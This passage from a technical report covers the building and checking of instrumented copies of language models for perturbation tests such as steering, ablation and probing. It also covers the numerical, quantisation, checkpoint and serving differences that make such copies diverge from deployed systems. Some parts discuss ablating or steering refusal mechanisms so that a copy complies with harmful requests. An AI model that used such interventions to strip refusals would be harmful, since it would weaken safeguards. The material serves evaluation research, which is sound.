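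Wrapping has its own disadvantages. PyTorch's standard hooks attach only at a module's inputs and outputs, so reaching a value computed partway through a module takes extra work. The wrapped model also keeps the original code's names, so the list of layers is called "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.layers" in Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a thin wrapper over NNsight that gives the parts the same names across more than 50 model variants while still running the original Hugging Face code.

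TransformerBridge, the new loader in TransformerLens 3, takes the same approach. For each architecture, an adapter records which module in the Hugging Face code is the attention block, which is the MLP and so on, and attaches the familiar hooks to them. According to Larson, it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at its release in April 2026. At that point it had no settled way to split a model across GPUs, so patching a model with several hundred billion parameters required a different tool.

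### Putting hooks into a serving engine

vLLM and SGLang are open-source engines that serve language models to many users at once. Hooks inside an engine make larger experiments affordable. If the company serves its model with the same engine, such a copy also shares more of the deployed system's code than a research copy does. Each of the engine's optimisations, however, makes it harder to place a hook correctly.

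Continuous batching combines tokens from different requests into one table, with a row for each token and no division between requests. If three requests contribute 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the hook receives 12 rows, and steering only the second request means changing rows 6 to 8. The requests in the table can change at every pass. vLLM-Lens, a plug-in for vLLM, reads the engine's record of where each request begins and applies the researcher's vector only to the target request's rows, so different users or experiments can share a pass.

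The engine may also split a long prompt into chunks and process them in separate passes. Row 1 of the table could then be token 4,001 of the prompt, so a hook that patches "the tenth token" needs the chunk's offset as well.

Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices among GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, the GPUs sum these results, and every GPU then holds the same residual stream. To steer the model by $v$ on eight GPUs, a researcher must add $v$ on each GPU after the sum, because adding it on each GPU before the sum would steer the model by $8v$. If the researcher adds $v$ on only one GPU after the sum, that GPU's copy of the stream will differ from the others from then on. vLLM-Lens therefore steers on every GPU but reads from only one, since the others hold identical copies.

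A CUDA graph is a recording of the instructions for a pass, which the GPU replays without waiting for the main processor. An ordinary PyTorch hook is a Python function that runs on the main processor, so it doesn't run when the graph is replayed. To use hooks, the engine must either fall back to "eager" execution, in which the main processor issues each instruction separately, or build the hooks into the recording. Version 1 of IBM's plug-in vLLM Hook, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), builds them into the recording by default for capturing hidden states, capturing attention inputs and steering.

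Fused operations cause a more basic difficulty, because the value the researcher wants may never exist in memory. An attention head computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the softmax gives one score for every pair of tokens. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the full table has 256 million entries for each head. FlashAttention, the standard method in fast engines, works through the tokens in blocks, keeps a running total and discards the scores along the way. There is then nothing for a hook to read or overwrite.

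Researchers can switch to ordinary attention, which is slower, or capture $Q$ and $K$ and recompute the attention scores afterwards, as vLLM Hook does. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies FlashAttention to save every score above a threshold $\tau$. Since a token's scores sum to one, at most $1/\tau$ scores per token can exceed the threshold, or 100 when $\tau = 0.01$. On Llama-3.1 8B, this raised the average time per generated token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing. Both methods let researchers read the scores but not change them, so patching an attention pattern still requires attention code that exposes the scores before using them.

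Goodfire avoided several of these problems because it needed less from the engine. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the company's modified version of SGLang for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire's engineers needed activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens of existing text. The model only had to process this text, not generate more, and CUDA graphs help little with that, so the engineers left them out. They captured the residual stream just after the eight GPUs had combined their results. A separate thread copied the activations to disk so that the model didn't have to wait. Goodfire later added steering to the same system and used it to alter the model's reasoning during generation.

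### How fast each kind of copy runs

Goodfire's system processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could process the 3 billion tokens in about six hours.

Most other measurements come from teams that built a faster tool and timed it against existing ones. Blum and colleagues at the Technion built OrigaMI on top of vLLM. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, which reads activations but doesn't alter them.

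| Tool | Task | Added cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Steer one layer of Llama-3.1 8B | 443% | Blum and colleagues |
| NNsight | Steer one layer of Llama-3.1 8B | 154% | Blum and colleagues |
| OrigaMI | Steer one layer of Llama-3.1 8B | 1.2% | Blum and colleagues |
| NNsight | Read seven points per layer, models of 4 to 14 billion parameters | 54–71% | Yu and colleagues |
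| PyTorch hooks | Read seven points per layer, models of 4 to 14 billion parameters | 34–60% | Yu and colleagues |
| DMI-Lib | Read seven points per layer, models of 4 to 14 billion parameters | 0.4–6.8% | Yu and colleagues |

The two sets of figures have different baselines. Blum and colleagues compared each tool with unmodified vLLM, so the 443% includes the general slowness of research code as well as the slowdown caused by the hook. Yu and colleagues compared these tools with ordinary Hugging Face code.

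The figures also seem to conflict with those of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who found that TransformerLens and NNsight took almost the same time, about a third of a second, to patch Llama-3.1 8B on 32 examples. This is probably because they timed a single pass over whole prompts, while Blum and colleagues timed generation, where each token requires a new pass and repeats the fixed overhead of issuing instructions from Python. Research code may be fast enough for an experiment that needs only the next token's logits, but it probably isn't for one that generates thousands of long steered answers.

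How much vLLM Hook slows a model depends largely on where the hooks run. Yu and colleagues found that version 0 took five to eight times as long per output token as plain vLLM, even at one request per second, because every hook stopped the model to copy data to main memory. Version 1 moved capture and steering into the CUDA graphs, and Ko and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as small.

vLLM-Lens extracted one layer's activations from a 30-billion-parameter model 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, in a test its developers ran on the cluster they had tuned it for. They have also used it on models of up to a trillion parameters spread over several machines. It is less flexible, however, because adding a new kind of hook requires editing the plug-in's source code.

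### Checking that the copy is correct

After choosing a tool, an evaluator still has to show that the copy computes the same thing as the original. The reference is usually the Hugging Face implementation, and the natural first test is to feed both the same tokens and compare their logits at every position.

If the copy has processed weights, its raw logits can differ from the original's even when nothing is wrong. TransformerLens' compatibility mode also centres the final matrix, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. This shift does not change the probabilities after softmax, so log-probabilities are the better comparison.

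A copy can match the reference's outputs on a few prompts and still have a misplaced hook. Comparing the residual stream after each layer is more informative, because a coding error usually appears as a sudden jump in the difference at one layer, which shows where to look. After folding, the researcher has to convert activations to common units before comparing them. TransformerLens has a setting that installs the old hook names but leaves the weights unprocessed. If the copy matches the reference with that setting but not after processing, the fault is in the processing, not the forward pass.

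None of this tests whether writing to a hook works. A simple test is to overwrite an activation with its own saved value, which should leave the output unchanged. The researcher can then ablate the same component in both the copy and the original code, using a plain PyTorch hook in the original, and check that the two outputs change by the same amount. A small model from the same family is enough to find most such errors.

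Dumas automated some of these checks. Whenever a researcher loads a model, nnterp tests that each module's output has the expected shape, that attention probabilities sum to one (if the researcher has enabled access to them), that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers doesn't let information flow from later tokens to earlier ones.

These tests caught a problem on the first day of version 4.54 of the Transformers library. In that version, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a bare table of activations instead of a tuple, a short list with that table as its first item. Older experiment code takes item 0 of whatever the layer returns, which had been the whole table but was now only the activations for the first prompt in the batch. The code can run without an error message and produce plausible numbers, and Dumas reports that the change silently broke many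 experiments. Dumas nevertheless calls nnterp's tests sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may get past them. For instance, a hook on the wrong module could pass the first and third tests if the module's output had the right shape.

Larson's team runs a similar suite for TransformerBridge, comparing each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that the hidden states vLLM Hook captures are numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's own extraction feature. That is good evidence that the hook reads the right value, but both methods depend on the same engine, so the comparison can't reveal a mistake in how vLLM implements the model.

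Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit because they round at different points, so the evaluator has to decide whether a small difference is harmless. Rerunning both programs with 64-bit numbers is a good way to find out. A 32-bit number holds about 7 significant decimal digits and a 64-bit number about 16, so rounding in 64-bit arithmetic is some 500 million times finer. A difference of $10^{-4}$ in 32-bit arithmetic should therefore fall to around $10^{-13}$ if it comes from rounding, but it will barely change if one program uses a wrong formula.

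Suppose a port sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ where the original has $10^{-5}$. For a vector with a variance of 1, the two normalised results differ by about 4.5 parts in a million. The 16-bit format common in serving, bfloat16, rounds to within a few parts in a thousand, so rounding would hide the mistake in an ordinary run, but it would be obvious in 64-bit arithmetic.

The 64-bit rerun suits rewritten and wrapped copies better than instrumented serving engines, whose fast attention code generally accepts only 16-bit numbers or smaller. At 64 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 64 gigabytes for its weights alone. Some model code also converts values to 32 bits inside its normalisation steps regardless of the precision requested, and the researcher has to change that code first. A few short prompts are enough, since the rerun is meant to check the formulas rather than measure behaviour.

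### Whether the hooks themselves change the computation

A hook that only reads should not change the model's output, and usually it doesn't. Yu and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model in vLLM by adding one type of hook at a time and comparing the output with the unhooked model's. In bfloat16, the output stayed bit-for-bit identical when the hooks read the residual stream, the MLPs or the attention output, but it changed when they read the queries and keys (the $Q$ and $K$ in the attention formula).

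Adding a hook changes the outputs because it prevents fusion. When the engine fuses successive steps, it can keep the intermediate result in 32 bits and round only at the end. A hook between the steps forces the engine to write that result to memory in the model's 16-bit format. In bfloat16, for example, 1.003 rounds to 1 because the next representable number is about 1.008, so the following step starts from 1. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with 32-bit numbers, the outputs matched exactly at every point they could hook, so the difference in bfloat16 came from rounding, not from a fault in the hook.

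Blum and colleagues report that OrigaMI without steering produces the same tokens as plain vLLM, which is a weaker result than a bit-for-bit match. They also acknowledge that some of their hooks break fused operations, but they present this as a loss of speed.

Some hooks require a larger change. To expose attention probabilities, nnterp must switch the model to ordinary attention, so the researcher is no longer testing the code that would have run without the hook. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently. Hooks also take up memory. When Blum and colleagues attached five large feature-extracting networks to Llama-3.1 70B, the networks occupied 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, and the engine could handle about 35 requests at a time instead of 50. Batch size can affect rounding, so even a hook that doesn't directly modify the model's values may change them slightly.

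An evaluator can measure all of these effects together by running the copy without hooks, then running it with hooks that add a vector of zeros. If the two runs differ by 0.01 in some logit, the evaluator can safely attribute a change of 5 in that logit to steering, but not a change of 0.02. The zero-vector run is also the right baseline, because it differs from the steered run only in the vector added.

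## Why a copy with the same weights can still diverge

A copy that passes every check of its formulas still won't match the deployed system digit for digit, because the two programs add numbers in different orders and round at different points. These differences are usually small, and an evaluator can measure them. Differences in the version of the weights, the settings or the software around the model can be much larger, and an evaluator may not know about them.

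### Rounding and the order of addition

BF16, short for bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 257 has to become 256 or 258, and the rule for ties gives 256. Therefore

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, where each output is a sum of thousands of products. GPUs usually store the running total in 32 bits, which keeps rounding errors small. But the order of addition still affects the last digits, and rounding the total to BF16 afterwards can turn a tiny difference into a full step between neighbouring BF16 values.

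A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, splits each sum into blocks whose sizes depend on the chip and on how many requests are in the batch. When several GPUs share a matrix, each adds up its own part before the results are combined. The exact sum of 256, 1, 1 and 1 is 259, but one GPU adding from left to right in BF16, rounding after each addition, gets 256, while two GPUs holding two numbers each get 256 + 2 = 258.

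A program that processes the same batch twice usually gives the same answer both times, but on a public service the batch changes with the number of other users. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this is the main reason nearly all such services can give different answers to the same prompt, and that it also happens on CPUs and Google's TPU chips.

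Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran Qwen3-8B in 12 configurations, combining three batch sizes with one, two, four or eight GPUs. They fixed the random seed, so ideally each problem would have received the same answer every time. Instead, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12.00 different answers per problem on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and Llama-3.1 8B gave 9.6. Qwen3-8B's accuracy varied by more than 4% when only the number of GPUs changed.

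Two copies can also diverge because they round at different points. A fused kernel can keep an intermediate result in 32 bits where separate kernels would round it to BF16. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) found that fusion moves the rounding in three places in Qwen models: the rotation that encodes token positions in attention, the gating step in the MLP, and the addition to the residual stream together with the normalisation that follows it. Hooked copies often run unfused code, so they can differ from a served model in all three places.

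### How a mixture-of-experts model amplifies small errors

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the usual MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Suppose the router picks four, and the fourth and fifth experts score 0.1200 and 0.1199. A rounding error of 0.0002 can swap them. Part of the layer's output then comes from different weights, which changes the input to every later layer.

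In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often two programs running the same weights choose different experts. They loaded Qwen1.5-MoE, a 24-layer model that uses four experts at a time, into vLLM and into Hugging Face's code. At 6,000 positions in generated text, they recorded which experts each program chose and its log-probabilities for the 256 most likely tokens. The two programs chose different experts in 3.69 layers per position on average and agreed in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. A conventional ("dense") model of the same generation served as a control.

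| Difference in log-probability between the two programs | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| 99% of differences are smaller than | 0.250 | 1.144 |
| Share larger than 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The standard deviation of the differences rose with the number of layers that disagreed, from 0.240 at positions where none did to 0.457 at positions where seven or more did. Even 0.240 is three times the dense model's figure. Yu, Zhao and colleagues suspect that disagreements at earlier tokens carry over, but they could not test this because only 0.25% of tokens followed text on which the two programs had agreed throughout. They also didn't force the programs to use the same experts, so the link between routing and drift is a correlation. The comparison with the dense model is rough because the two models also differ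 in size.

Programs that share more code may diverge less. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logits of its hooked copy of Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, differ from the original's by around 0.002 in half precision. It recommends reducing these errors by leaving the weights unprocessed and raising the numerical precision.

In a perturbation test, a change in which expert receives a token can matter more than a change in the logits. Suppose an evaluator ablates one expert on the copy and the answer changes. The served model may have sent that token to a different expert, and then the same ablation would have had no effect at that layer. An evaluator can avoid this by recording which experts one program chooses and making the other program use the same ones. Some developers already do this during training.

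### Two programs scoring the same text

Much of the evidence on this drift comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model's weights to make its well-rewarded answers more likely. A fast engine such as vLLM generates the answers, and a separate training program recomputes each token's probability. Both programs use the same weights and text, so any differences between their probabilities come from the software. An evaluator faces much the same problem when an instrumented copy runs on different software from the deployed model.

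*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that the inference and training programs gave to each token of a sentence Qwen3-8B wrote under greedy decoding. The two programs nearly agree at most positions. The sentence begins "The problem states that", but at the fourth word the training program gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon followed by a blank line. The inference program ranked "that" first, while the training program gave it at most 44%, so the gap between the two tokens' logits must have differed by at least $\ln(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$ between the programs.

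An average hides such positions. When the same paper compared the two programs while training the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the mean difference in log-probability was small in each batch, but the largest differences for individual tokens were near 1.0. At a difference of 1.0, one program assigns a token 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

Ke and colleagues estimated that the average KL divergence between vLLM and Hugging Face's code was 0.0004 to 0.0007 nats per token for three Qwen models. At those rates, it takes roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tokens of text to raise the odds that one program rather than the other wrote it by a factor of 25. Making both programs round in the same three places removed only 9% to 26% of the divergence, so most of it had other causes, such as different attention kernels.

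These small differences can ruin a training run. In one experiment in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters improved for 280 steps and then deteriorated, its reward falling from 0.574 to 0.255. The reward rose to 0.753 when the engine matched the training program exactly. However, training feeds the error back into the weights at every step, which doesn't happen in a copy with fixed weights.

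The paper also reports a result closer to a perturbation test. Each training step changes the weights slightly, which should make some tokens more likely and others less likely. During the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction when vLLM generated the tokens, and none did when the two programs matched exactly. This suggests that for a very small change to a network, even the direction of the effect can depend on the software.

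### Making two programs agree bit for bit

Batch-invariant kernels fix the block sizes and the order of addition, so one request's result no longer depends on the other requests in the batch. VeXact, the engine in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, combines such kernels with the training program's model code, so its log-probabilities are bitwise identical to the training program's.

Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee identical outputs when the number of GPUs changes. With these kernels alone, Qwen3-8B still gave about eight different answers per problem across the 12 configurations. Zhang and colleagues therefore arranged each sum as a fixed binary tree, which adds neighbouring numbers in pairs, then adds those results in pairs, and so on. The tree is the same whether it runs on one GPU or is split across eight. All 12 configurations then gave identical answers, and the gap between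 vLLM on four GPUs and the training program disappeared.

Together, the two kinds of kernel made Qwen3-8B 22% to 63% slower. Few companies would accept that slowdown on a busy service, although Zhang and colleagues expect faster versions. An evaluator who installs these kernels only on the copy will get repeatable results, but the copy still won't match a server that adds numbers in a different order.

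### One flipped token in a long answer

A flipped token matters more in generated text than in a single forward pass, because everything after it continues a different text. If rounding changes the chosen token at one position in 1,000, and the positions are independent, the chance that a 1,000-token answer differs somewhere is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

For a 100-token answer the chance is about 10%, and for 5,000 tokens of written reasoning it is over 99%.

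Suppose an evaluator steers the copy on 200 prompts, and 130 of its 1,000-token answers differ from the served model's. At this flip rate, about 126 would have differed without steering.

Rounding also affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models the drift as a shift of at most a small $\epsilon$ in each logit, and proves that the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ then changes by at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the log-probability of a 99% token can change by only 0.002, while that of a 1% token can change by almost 0.2, enough to raise its probability to about 1.2%. Safety tests often concern unlikely tokens, such as the first word of a compliant answer from a model that almost always refuses.

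On the mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that the drift in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, was about as large for confident predictions as for unconfident ones. An evaluator who measures perturbation effects in log-odds can therefore use roughly the same threshold for likely and unlikely tokens.

### Keeping rounding out of a perturbation result

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by using the baseline described earlier, an unperturbed run of the same hooked copy with the same batch size, precision and number of GPUs. Comparing a steered copy with the company's unsteered service would mix the effect of steering with other differences between the two programs.

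Scoring fixed text also helps, and a verifier does this when replaying a provider's answers. The evaluator runs one written answer through the copy with and without the perturbation and compares the probability of each token, so a flipped token can't change the text that follows. But fixed text can't show what a steered model would write. To measure that, the evaluator has to generate many answers in each condition and compare rates, such as the share of refusals, instead of individual answers.

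A small effect counts only if it exceeds the rounding floor, the amount by which a measurement varies when only the rounding changes. The evaluator can estimate this floor by running the unperturbed copy at several batch sizes and, if possible, on different numbers of GPUs. Repeating an identical run isn't enough, because it will usually reproduce the same digits and suggest a floor of zero. But even a trivial perturbation can change which way later values round.

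Averaging over many prompts reduces random rounding errors, so it can reveal smaller effects. It doesn't remove a consistent offset, such as one caused by rounding in a different place.

The size of the floor depends on the model. If the copy and the server differ as much as the two programs did in the comparison by Yu, Zhao and colleagues, an effect of 0.5 on one token's log-probability would be detectable in the dense model but not in the mixture-of-experts model.

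Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar standard to whole training runs. They train a small Qwen model several times in the same way and measure the KL divergence between the results. They report other deviations as multiples of this baseline, which shows whether a deviation is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. When a quantised engine generated the text, training without a correction ended at 12.7 times the baseline, while training with a standard correction ended at 0.74 times, within ordinary variation.

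### Quantised weights

The published weights of a model may be in 16-bit precision while the company serves an 8-bit or 4-bit version. Conversely, an evaluator whose hardware has little memory may test a 4-bit copy of a model that the company serves at 16 bits. In both cases, the two sets of weights differ by much more than the rounding errors that arise during computation.

Steering seems to transfer fairly well from a full-precision model to its quantised copy. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) tests methods for reducing toxic language in a Granite and a Gemma model. It fits each steering map (a rule for shifting activations) on the full-precision model, applies it to the quantised one, and compares the result with that of a map fitted on the quantised model. In 24 comparisons, covering four maps, three strengths and both models, toxicity never differed significantly between the transferred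 map and the one fitted on the quantised model. This doesn't show that the two maps work equally well, since small differences could have gone undetected.

Quantising the unsteered models to NF4, a 4-bit format, shifted their average activations by 7% to 11%, compared with 2% to 3% for INT8, an 8-bit format. NF4 also raised toxicity by 12% in Granite and 8% in Gemma, although the Gemma increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. An evaluator testing a full-precision copy of the NF4 model might therefore estimate the effect of steering correctly but still underestimate how toxic the deployed model is.

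In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) found a similar pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a separate steering vector at each precision from the same example texts and compared it with the 16-bit vector. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. The lowest value corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees.

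*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how much a steering vector depends on the examples used to compute it. For most datasets, a vector computed from 100 example pairs had a similarity above 0.9 to the vector from the full set of 500, and with 150 pairs the similarity exceeded 0.95. Storing the weights in 4 bits therefore seems to rotate a steering vector no more than computing it from a different, modest-sized set of examples does.

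The baseline was less stable in this experiment too. Without steering, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 54.5% to 36.5% under NF4. Bhandari and Wade also compared how much steering the text's sentiment reduced accuracy at each precision, after adjusting the steering strength to give the same change in sentiment. INT8 made almost no difference, and the NF4 result was inconclusive.

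A steering strength that works on the copy could break the served model if quantisation even slightly changes the strength at which the model fails. When Bhandari and Wade steered models towards shorter reasoning, the text shrank by 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the model abruptly failed. An evaluator should therefore test a range of strengths.

Neither steering experiment covers refusals or ablation. Bhandari and Wade quantised only the weights, but some serving engines also store activations and the saved attention data for earlier tokens at low precision, so there is less evidence on steering for those systems.

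### Later checkpoints and adapters

The company may have trained the deployed model further since the evaluator obtained a checkpoint, and the outputs alone may not reveal whether this made a difference. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a test range, a simulated network for practising cyberattacks, in 6 of 10 runs. The earlier checkpoint had finished it in 3 of 10. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.37 (Fisher's exact test), so these runs are too few to establish whether the versions differ. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need a little over 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

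Someone with both sets of weights can separate a change of version from a change of software. Li, Zhou and Lan do this by scoring the same token three times. Let $q_{\text{old}}$ be the probability from the serving engine with the old weights, and let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the probabilities from the second program with the old and new weights:

$$\ln p_{\text{new}} - \ln q_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(\ln p_{\text{new}} - \ln p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{(\ln p_{\text{old}} - \ln q_{\text{old}})}_{\text{software}}$$

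In the experiments, the drift from software stayed about the same throughout training, while the drift from weights grew with the updates. An evaluator could therefore probably measure the software drift once and reuse the figure, but would have to check the weights again after each release.

How well a finding about a model's internals holds up after further training depends on the training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict something about a prompt from the model's activations. He trained them on four base models to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, using prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, one tuned to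 follow instructions and one trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. Even so, the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts. The probes were already imperfect, wrongly flagging 29% to 42% of the harmless requests in the second set that sounded harmful. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available checkpoints' activations had barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's.

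Rotation may harm a steering vector more than a probe. A probe still works if the two groups of prompts stay on opposite sides of its boundary. But after a 35-degree rotation, the base model's steering vector has only $\cos 35° \approx 0.82$ of its length along the successor's direction, and $\sin 35° \approx 0.57$ at right angles to it. Steering adds both components to the activations, and the second may change something else.

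Further training may also affect some token positions more than others. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions in six families. Probes trained on the base models, including ones for a text's authorship, still worked on the post-trained versions at the text's own tokens, but only partly at the final position, where the model forms its answer. For one Gemma model and one set of texts, they hardly worked at that position. Researchers usually compute steering vectors from the last token, so a vector computed before further training may come from the position where the two versions differ most.

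Probes can also keep working through long stretches of initial training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A probe trained on one model's checkpoint at step 400,000 reached an AUC of 0.74 on the final checkpoint, more than two million steps later. The paper attributes this to the architecture, independent of the weight values, but the checkpoints also come from the same training run, which may help explain the result. Tsatsos cites earlier work on models with hidden triggers, in which directions carried over between models trained from the same base model but not between models trained from different ones.

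Refusals are a particular concern because developers often change them between versions. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues that found the internal computation behind refusals depends on the post-training method. If a company retrains its model's refusals, an ablation result from an earlier checkpoint may no longer apply, even if the new version refuses the same requests.

An adapter can also make the copy differ from the deployed model. The company leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ for a task or customer, and serves $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 adapter adds about 131,000 numbers to the original 16.8 million. An evaluator who downloads only the base weights tests a version without that training.

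### Prompts, sampling rules and filters

A copy with the same weights also needs the same input to reproduce the deployed model's activations. Companies usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text, and it can change every activation the model computes after it. Ablating a component may stop refusals in a copy run without a system prompt but not in one whose system prompt also calls for refusal. It may also stop refusals only in the copy with the system prompt, if the model follows those instructions through the ablated component.

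Sampling rules can keep a network's behaviour from showing in its output. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's software considers only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability that is typically 0.99 or 0.999. In the earlier example of a harmful request, the target gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.09 and "Sure" 0.01. With a threshold of 0.99, the first two tokens reach the threshold, so the service never begins an answer with "Sure". A copy that samples without a threshold begins with "Sure" once in 100 answers. If a perturbation raises "Sure" to 0.02 and lowers "Sorry" to 0.89, the rate doubles on the copy, but on the service it rises from zero to one in 50, because the first two tokens now total only 0.98.

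Many services also run classifiers, separate from the model's weights, that block some prompts or answers. If an ablated copy explains how to make a weapon, that is evidence about the network, but the complete service might still have blocked the answer.

### Faults in the serving system

Anthropic's postmortem describes three faults that degraded its models' answers in August and September 2025. The company blames all three on its infrastructure, not on the models. It serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the faults affected different models and platforms at different times.

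The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, so an evaluator who sent 100 independent requests had a 45% chance of missing it. After a routine change on 29 August, it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong servers, so some users got far more bad answers than others.

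The second fault came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A perturbation test on a copy with correct software would give no information about those answers.

The third fault began with a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. As a result, the program sometimes excluded the most likely token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, after rewriting the code to fix the mismatch. Removing it exposed a separate error in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model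 configurations.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. An outside evaluator can run a similar check by sending a fixed set of prompts to each platform around the time of the perturbation test and comparing the answers with the copy's. But a copy may not reproduce every fault it is meant to help explain. The error in the third case appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so adding hooks could make a similar fault disappear.

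## Why equal outputs do not guarantee equal responses to perturbation

A trained surrogate could match the target's outputs on every prompt and still respond differently from the target when someone changes its internals, so the third premise needs separate evidence. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how the premise can fail.

### Interventional equivalence and the map between parts

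Before comparing how two models respond to perturbation, an evaluator has to say which change in one model corresponds to which change in the other. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, does this with two maps. A state map $\tau$ translates one model's activations into the other's, and an intervention map $\omega$ translates perturbations. Asiaee uses them to compare a network with a simplified explanation of it, but the definition also works for a target $T$ and a surrogate $S$. Let $S(x; i)$ be the surrogate's output on prompt $x$ under perturbation $i$, and let $\omega(i)$ be the matching perturbation of the target. The average disagreement is

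$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; i \sim \Pi}\Big[d\big(T(x;\omega(i)),\; S(x;i)\big)\Big]$$

where $d$ scores the difference between two outputs from 0 to 1, $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution of prompts and $\Pi$ a distribution of perturbations. The models are interventionally equivalent, for those prompts and perturbations, if $R$ is zero or below a stated tolerance. Behavioural equivalence is the special case in which $i$ changes nothing.

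The result depends on both $\Pi$ and the prompts. In one of Asiaee's examples, the tester swaps each internal variable, with probability $p$, for its value from another run. A model that does well at $p = 0.1$, where few variables are swapped, may still fail at $p = 0.5$.

The result also depends on $\omega$. Likewise, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) states that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on how their variables are aligned. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, describes the two as having the same counterfactual behaviour when they match in this sense.

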